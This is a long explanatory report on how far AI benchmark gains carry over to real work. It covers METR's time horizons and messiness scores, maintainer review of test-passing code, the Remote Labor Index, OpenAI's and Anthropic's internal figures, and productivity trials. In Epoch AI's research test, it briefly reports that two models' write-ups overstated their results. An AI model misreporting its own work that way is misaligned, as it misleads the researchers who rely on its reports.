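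In some areas, a time horizon makes little sense. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so video length is a poor measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR doesn't know why. The result doesn't fit well with its method, which expects models to do worse on tasks that take people longer, because more expensive jobs presumably take longer.

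### Why people still did ten-minute jobs

In 2025, when the best AI task horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI asked why AI had not taken over the many tasks that take a person ten minutes. Most emails take less than an hour to write, for example, but people were still writing them. Epoch AI gave three main answers.

The first objection was that task horizons depend heavily on the subject. A chart based on chess would have shown computers with horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, and nobody would have concluded that they could do office work. On OSWorld, people completed about 73% of the tasks, with a median time of under two minutes, while the best AI system completed 42.5%.

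The second answer was reliability. Real tasks often require success rates of 95% or more, and Epoch AI calculated that a one-hour horizon would shrink to less than a minute at a 99% success rate. The people METR timed also failed about half of the one-hour tasks, but some of them gave up out of boredom or lacked the right expertise, so a suitable employee would fail less often.

Finally, real jobs combine tasks that are hard to separate. A model can write a polite reply to a job offer in seconds, but it has no information about whether the recipient wants the job or what was said about it over lunch. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording people's conversations to supply the rest of the context would raise serious privacy and security problems.

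Computer use has improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. These scores aren't comparable with the 42.5% on the original OSWorld, but a task that takes a fast model 40 minutes is probably much longer than the two-minute tasks of 2025. So trouble with clicking no longer explains much of the gap between benchmarks and office work, though missing context still could. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

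### Growth at stricter standards and in other subjects

METR replies to both objections that the other horizons are growing too. In its original study, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, a stricter standard delays automation by a fixed period, as in the table above, but doesn't prevent it.

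The match between the doubling times of 213 and 212 days is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. Later figures suggest that the 80% horizon has grown more slowly. In the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, it grew only about fourfold while the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, although the figures come from two versions of the suite and the choice of curve may account for part of the difference. A fourfold rise is still two doublings in a year, close to METR's original long-run rate. The 80% figures therefore support exponential growth, but give less support to a doubling time of three or four months for dependable work.

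Growth in other subjects also tends to favor METR's case, but it is uneven. METR found no subject in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. Performance on computer-use tasks was improving about as fast as on software tasks but was roughly two years behind. At the rate Tesla's self-driving software was improving, however, closing a fiftyfold gap would take more than nine years. The recent speed-up Epoch AI measured was also mainly in programming and mathematics.

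These trends can't be extended safely to work that nobody has measured. METR cites management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, whose main skills hardly appear in any of the nine benchmarks. Benchmark makers may also prefer subjects where they expect progress soon. METR expects real work to be harder for AI than benchmark tasks in the same subject, but in 2025 it didn't know whether the gap was a constant factor or was growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing, and that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are already 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own work.

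## Automatically graded tasks compared with real work

A program can check the results of most tests on which AI does well, but it can't check the results of most jobs. Skeptics therefore argue that the scores overstate what AI can do for an employer. Studies support them, finding that models succeed less often when a person judges whether the result is good enough, and do especially badly when the task is to decide what is worth doing. The size of the gap is harder to establish. Naam's comparison puts it at more than thirtyfold for AI research, but part of that comes from how he measured it.

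### Why benchmarks use automatic grading

METR tests a model on its TH1.1 suite by running six attempts at each of 228 tasks, or 1,368 attempts in all. A program can score them cheaply and by the same standard every time, whereas people are slower and less consistent. When Kwa and colleagues had programmers score a small set of AI-written code by hand, the project's maintainers averaged 3.5 minutes per attempt and outside contractors averaged 8. At the maintainers' speed, scoring 1,368 attempts would take 80 hours. The maintainers' scores also agreed closely with each other (correlations of 88% to 91%), while the contractors' did not (50% to 60%). Reliable human grading therefore needs people who know the project, and their time is expensive.

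Automatic grading also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. The grading program needs an answer in a fixed format and a rule for success, so the task's writer has already decided much of what an employee would have to work out. Naam calls this a selection bias toward clear-cut tasks, even within computer science.

METR's original tasks were also simpler than real work in other ways. None involved cooperating or competing with anyone. The environment usually changed only when the model acted on it, and a single mistake was rarely as damaging as it can be in chess. The tasks also required little context, which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use but most outside experts don't know and the instructions don't include. For example, a programmer who maintains a project may recognize a bug from an earlier one and know whether the organization would prefer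 a quick patch or a thorough repair.

### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much these differences matter. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy," and two contractors and a researcher judged which of them applied to each of the longer tasks in METR's first suite. A task gets one point per feature:

| Aspect of the task | Features that add a point |
|---|---|
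| Goals and scoring | Scoring is not fully automatic; the scoring rule is partly unstated; the result must meet needs that the instructions don't spell out; the task provides no way to check an answer |
| Surroundings | Things change without the agent acting; causes are hard to separate; the agent must coordinate in real time; opponents exploit its mistakes |
| Consequences | A resource can run out; the agent can't easily start over; an early mistake can do permanent damage |
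| Demands on the agent | The situation is unusual; the agent must seek out information; it must modify itself or build new tools; it must lastingly improve its own general performance |
| Origin | The task comes from real work or represents it, and nobody has simplified it |

METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. METR's evidence on messiness therefore comes from tasks that are less messy than research.

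Messier tasks were harder for AI than their length alone would predict. Each additional messiness point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. On a success curve with a typical slope (*β* = 0.6), a drop from 50% to 42% is equivalent to making the task 1.5 times as long. If each point multiplies the equivalent length by that factor, a task with eight points is as hard as a three-point task that takes people six or seven times as long. A research paper with 12 points would be as hard as a three-point task that takes about 30 times as long, although 12 points is far outside the range METR tested.

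Kwa and colleagues split METR's tasks into a messier and a less messy half and found that models improved at a similar rate on both. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. Models did worse on the messier half throughout, but their success rates there showed no sign of leveling off. This suggests that messiness delays progress but doesn't stop it. However, the messier half contained few short tasks with high messiness scores, so the result may not extend to work much messier than METR's tasks.

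METR may also have overestimated the penalty for messiness, because it chose features that it expected to give the models trouble. Such expectations can be wrong. In one experiment, the task was to find a fact in a collection of research files. METR made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and no longer saying which report contained the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report," which was called the "ARA report" in the files. The model often searched for the wrong name, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

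### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can directly measure what automatic grading of code misses by asking people to review code that has already passed its tests. A project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. They care both whether the code works and whether others will be able to read and maintain it.

Kwa and colleagues also tried human grading when they gave three models from 2024 the five issues from their experiment comparing maintainers with outside contractors. The easiest issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes. The models failed in all of about 30 attempts. They knew the project's tools better than the contractors did, but they struggled with the larger context of a real codebase.

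In August 2025 METR graded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, checking both whether it passed the projects' own tests and whether it was ready to merge. The code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge. The code that passed typically lacked adequate tests of its own or had problems with documentation, formatting or general quality. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix it, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take for the whole task. With only 18 tasks, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, but the finding that working code still needs repair doesn't depend on the exact rate.

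The repairs also show that work that fails review can still be useful. If a developer saves two-thirds of the time on 38% of the tasks, the total saving is about 25%, minus the time spent checking failed attempts.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) written by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of those that had passed the benchmark's tests. To account for inconsistent reviewing, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR adjusted the AI results, which lowered the rejection rate to about half.

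A benchmark score can't simply be cut in half, however, because the models had one attempt and couldn't respond to the reviewers' comments, while a human contributor usually revises a change before a project accepts it. Many of the complaints also concerned things that a project could explain in its instructions. METR found some signs that approval by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but considered this evidence weaker than the evidence for the gap itself.

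### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests whether AI can deliver a complete piece of paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including product animations, architectural plans, video editing and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of nearly 29, and half paid $200 or less.

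Each AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupted or empty files, left out parts of the work, or produced a video lasting a few seconds when the client had asked for several minutes. Nearly half of the deliverables were of poor quality.

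Models were doing much better on other benchmarks. GPT-5 already had a time horizon of more than two hours on METR's software tasks, and the leading models were solving most of SWE-bench Verified. But the freelance projects differed from those tasks in other ways besides human judgment. Much of the freelance work was visual or used specialized design software, which was a weakness of the models at the time, and a project with one serious fault earned no credit. The scores therefore show that programming skill did not carry over to freelance work in general, but they don't show how much of the shortfall came from vague goals and how much from poor tools. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

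### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies can observe how their agents do on real work because their own staff use them all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI agent to read researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the coding agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

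In November OpenAI published figures on how often agents completed tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting a curve of METR's type to these figures gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's real work. The calculation treats each range as a single task length, 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer one:

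| Tasks delegated at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat faster than METR's original seven-month trend. At that rate, agents would be improving at real work about as fast as on the benchmarks. The 80% horizon hardly grew and would take about 19 months to double. The 80% horizon is much less certain, because estimating it requires extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had completed 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes.

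Changes in what people delegate also affect the trend. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could explain the improvement. Researchers who learn which tasks suit an agent will see its success rate rise even if the agent stays the same. But researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, and the success rate will then understate the agents' progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and long tasks than before, so this second effect is quite plausible.

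Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. According to EconoTimes, between August 1 and October 18 agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% when writing code to run and serve finished models. Programming is one of AI's best subjects on benchmarks, so subject alone can't explain the difference. This kind of code has to work within a large existing system, and most benchmarks leave out that context. The coding tasks may also have been longer.

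In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because an intern can have a supervisor and well-defined assignments. The same agents can look more capable when the standard is occasional success with guidance than when it is regular success without it.

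### Naam's thirtyfold gap

Naam uses these company figures to argue that METR's chart misleads people about real work. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, which published its data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The horizons he derives from METR's chart for the same models are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also compares the company data with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, whose horizons are more than 110 times as long.

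Naam estimated the nine-hour and six-hour horizons, which METR hadn't measured, from the models' scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, using the past relationship between those scores and METR's horizons. A steady rise in the ECI corresponds to repeated doublings of the horizon, so a small error in a model's score produces a larger error in its estimated horizon. The estimates are least reliable for the newest models, whose scores are higher than those of any model METR had tested.

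Critics have questioned this use of the ECI, but replacing it would probably not close the gap. Faisal reports a 40-hour horizon for the leading models on METR's own tasks, about 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data. The 40-hour figure doesn't depend on the ECI, though it rests mostly on estimates of how long the tasks take people.

Another reply is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. The necessary data may not exist, for example, or the idea a researcher wants to test may not work. METR checks that a person can complete its tasks, but nobody does this for everyday assignments. Impossible tasks affect horizon estimates most at high success rates. If 10% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 20-fold. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be about 44 minutes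 and the gap about 12-fold.

The two sets of human times may also not be comparable. In METR's small experiment, contractors new to the code took at least five times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the company's systems, contractors would have needed much longer for the same tasks. Correcting for even a fivefold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to less than sevenfold, so the original gap would reflect the employees' experience as much as AI performance.

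Staff choose what to delegate, which could bias the comparison in either direction. OpenAI's researchers may keep the hardest work for themselves, in which case agents would do even worse on a random sample of research tasks. Researchers may also do trivial jobs themselves or give agents difficult problems they are unlikely to solve, since a failed attempt takes little staff time.

Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, as some critics have suggested, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's tasks than their benchmark scores predict. Naam criticizes Anthropic for not publishing comparable data and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

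Naam bases his claim that the gap is growing on the 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. The rough calculation from OpenAI's March and October figures shows the same pattern. But it also shows the 50% horizon growing quickly, so Naam has stronger evidence about dependable, unattended work than about progress in general. His ratio for early September is even larger, at 133, but it compares OpenAI's result with an estimate for the strongest models from any company, so it partly measures the difference between models.

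Together, the replies could account for most of the thirtyfold gap, but only if several of them are right. AI research at these companies is also a favorable case for AI, since the users are experts and much of the work is programming. If a severalfold gap remained, a manager who took METR's horizons literally would still overestimate what AI can do in real work.

### Tests of research judgment

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and choosing a new research direction has both problems. Newsroom America notes that the main question about METR's results is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to such work.

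Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that require judgment in METR's November 2026 update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. The second result is more informative about the gap between AI and people. Most people would also struggle to design an evaluation that specialists would want to use, so the first result doesn't show how far behind the models are. Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

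In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a good research idea themselves by asking them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results, so such work would be risky to use without checking.

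This test had a clear numerical goal, so the models could measure whether an idea worked, but they didn't find a good enough one. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results can't show whether models have become more inventive.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers who already have their own answer may be hard to please. Still, the outcome fits the other evidence that agents can write the code and run the experiments before they can produce a result that specialists accept.

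All of these tests are from the second half of 2026, so none of them shows how fast research judgment is improving. OpenAI's reports offer some hints. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text its coding agents produced for researchers, but plans are short, so the agents' role in planning may not have been small. According to The Rundown AI, researchers interviewed for the November report complained about agents' judgment and about "AI slop." They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

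## Field studies of productivity

Field studies compare people's normal work with and without AI, so they show directly whether skill on tests leads to real output. Skeptics favor field studies partly because the best-known result supports them. In early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Later studies point to real gains, especially inside AI companies, but nobody has measured their size well. The most careful method stopped working when programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the largest claims depend on self-reports, counts of code, or evidence that Anthropic has kept secret.

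### What a trial measures

A benchmark records whether a model completes a task. It leaves out the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model, and checking and repairing its work. It also can't show how quickly the same people would have finished without the model.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people or tasks at random to work with AI or without it, then compare the results. Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose when to use AI. If they save it for easy jobs, those jobs will go quickly whether or not the AI helps.

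Some trials measure speed, the time a given task takes, while others measure volume, such as the number of changes a programmer makes to a project. Employers care most about the value of the work, which is the hardest to measure. AI can change speed, volume and value by very different amounts.

A trial can still use an unrealistic task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server as fast as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, took 56% less time. But few programmers work mainly on small, self-contained tasks like this one, and Copilot's model was probably trained on many similar programs.

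### METR's 2025 trial

The trial that skeptics cite most often had developers do real work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

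Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each job. Because the developers defined the jobs before the coin flip, they couldn't bias the results in AI's favor by using it on easier work or splitting one job into several.

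The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 of the tasks and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

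Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a developer would finish about 16% fewer tasks per hour. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks where they could use AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this.

Everyone whom Becker and colleagues asked had expected the opposite:

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a job that takes 60 minutes without AI |
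|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. Their mistake was about AI in particular, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. The developers also reported their own working times, but reporting how long a job took is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken under other conditions.

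### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using interviews, surveys and screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence for the rest.

The recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Developers lose time when they read and test a suggestion and then reject it. Over-optimism about AI is another of the five explanations, because developers who expect too much of it will keep losing time this way.

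The other three concern the setting. The projects were large and complex, and much of what a contributor needs to know about them was never written down. The developers had this knowledge and the AI didn't. The slowdown was also greater on tasks the developers knew well.

The developers mostly used some of the best models available at the time. Most of them worked in similar editors with and without AI, and this group still took 24% longer with AI. Cheating was rare, and other ways of measuring and analyzing the times gave similar results.

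A common reply to the trial is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This doesn't rule out a benefit after hundreds of hours, and any comparison within a group of 16 people is weak. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. A person might reasonably prefer to work that way even if a 60-minute task took 71 minutes, and might remember the task as having taken less time.

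Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from the trial. They said AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to speed up even this group. The trial is strong evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their own speed, but it covers only one kind of programmer and the models of early 2025.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They worked on over 800 tasks. In February 2026 METR (2026) published the results, together with a warning that they were unreliable:

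| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Ten of the original 16, later trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers, later trial | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, so Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected to online posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. There is stronger evidence that the effect changed since the first trial than that it is now 18%. A rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent suggests that, if nothing had changed, a swing from 19% more time to 18% less would happen by chance about one time in 40.

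The main problem was that developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI saves 60% of the time on three of them and 5% on the other seven. The average saving across all ten is 21.5%. If the developer keeps the three jobs on which AI helps most out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

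METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the true speedup, and it concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models do speed developers up materially. But the trial had other faults that could bias the result in either direction. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

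The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated speedups of 5% to 25% for different mixes of tasks and developers. It deliberately used assumptions that favored high figures, to test how much the missing tasks could matter. Even so, the estimates are far below the gains that many developers report. However, they can't account for developers who refused to take part at all, who may be the ones AI helps most.

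METR is considering other designs, each with a weakness. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. If METR chose the tasks itself, developers couldn't withhold any, but the work would be less realistic. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more people would probably refuse to take part.

### Trials in companies

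Larger studies at ordinary companies found gains, though they counted output instead of timing fixed tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined randomized trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company gave some of their programmers access to Copilot. Outside software, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support workers whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers.

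| Study | Sample | Outcome | Effect of AI | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | Time on tasks defined in advance | 19% more time | Speed |
| METR, later trial | 57 developers | Time on tasks defined in advance | 4% to 18% less time, uncertain | Speed |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers | Completed pull requests | 26% more | Volume |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support workers | Customer problems solved per hour | 15% more | Volume |

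The estimated 26% increase in completed pull requests has a wide margin of error, from about 6% to 46%. If the pull requests were of the usual size, completing 26% more in the same time would mean spending about 21% less time on each. But AI might lead programmers to split their work into smaller pull requests. Becker and colleagues raised this objection to earlier field experiments on programming, which had found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests.

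METR's 2025 trial shows how misleading it can be to measure productivity by lines of code. For tasks of the same expected length, developers wrote 47% more lines when they could use AI. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote about 24% more code per hour. A company that counted only lines of code would have recorded a productivity gain even though AI was slowing its developers down. Some of the extra code may have been useful, for example as additional tests, but Becker and colleagues couldn't establish whether it was.

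Differences between the workers may explain the mixed results as much as differences in measurement do. Less experienced programmers gained more in the trials by Cui and colleagues. In customer support, newer and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work. METR's developers were experts, so AI could have slowed them down while still helping the average employee. The company studies also tested tools that suggested text or code, not agents that complete whole jobs, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

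### Speed without as much value

Surveys are cheap and can include AI enthusiasts who refuse to join trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

The speedup people report can differ from the increase in the value of their work because AI changes which tasks they choose. Suppose AI makes a researcher's main work 1.5 times as fast. In a 40-hour week, she spends 30 hours on that work and does what used to take 45. She spends the other ten hours on interactive charts that would have taken 75 hours by hand. Her week's output would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she reports a threefold speedup. But if an hour of making charts by hand is worth only a fifth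 as much as an hour of her main work, the charts are worth 15 hours of main work. Her week's output is then worth 60 hours of main work, or 1.5 times as much as before.

Even the lower figures may be too high. The respondents were not a random sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the value.

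The respondents estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove the respondents wrong. But because developers in the trial mistook a slowdown for a speedup, a reported doubling can't be treated as a measured one.

### Code written by Claude

The most dramatic figures come from AI companies' reports on their own staff. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that a later securities filing put the figure for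 the third quarter at more than 45 times.

If the two multiples count the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. The engineers are unlikely to have become five times as productive in three months. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

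AI coding also makes it possible to do work that would never have been worth a person's time. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to spend four years on them, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of valuable work.

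Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. Suppose it takes 40% of the time and AI makes it 45 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. A 100-hour job now takes 60 + 40/45, or about 61 hours. The engineer's output rises by only 64%, and could rise by at most 67% even if AI wrote the code instantly. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, since its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

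In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, had found that a similar survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

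In September, Anthropic introduced a measure of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The figure was 26% in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude rate how far AI had automated them. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

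This share had been below 1% in February. Part of the steep rise may come from the cutoff between levels, because a modest improvement can turn many jobs that Claude did jointly with people into jobs that it leads. The measure also doesn't show how much more research gets done, since a team could hand a quarter of its work to Claude and still be waiting for the same experiments to finish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

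To measure the overall effect, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

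The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

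METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. By that estimate, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without help from AI.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and some of the measures between researchers' work and the final benchmark scores.

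Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, but it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. It also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

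The published measure has the same weaknesses as other benchmark evidence. METR said the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, not messier work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic's earlier progress may also have looked slower than it was. The assessment is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster, but weaker evidence that its researchers get more done.

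### From a faster researcher to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling the pace would require a very large speedup in the researchers' own work, even though it may sound modest next to 45 times as much code. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate while the overall rate of progress doubles, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast, allowing for some uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

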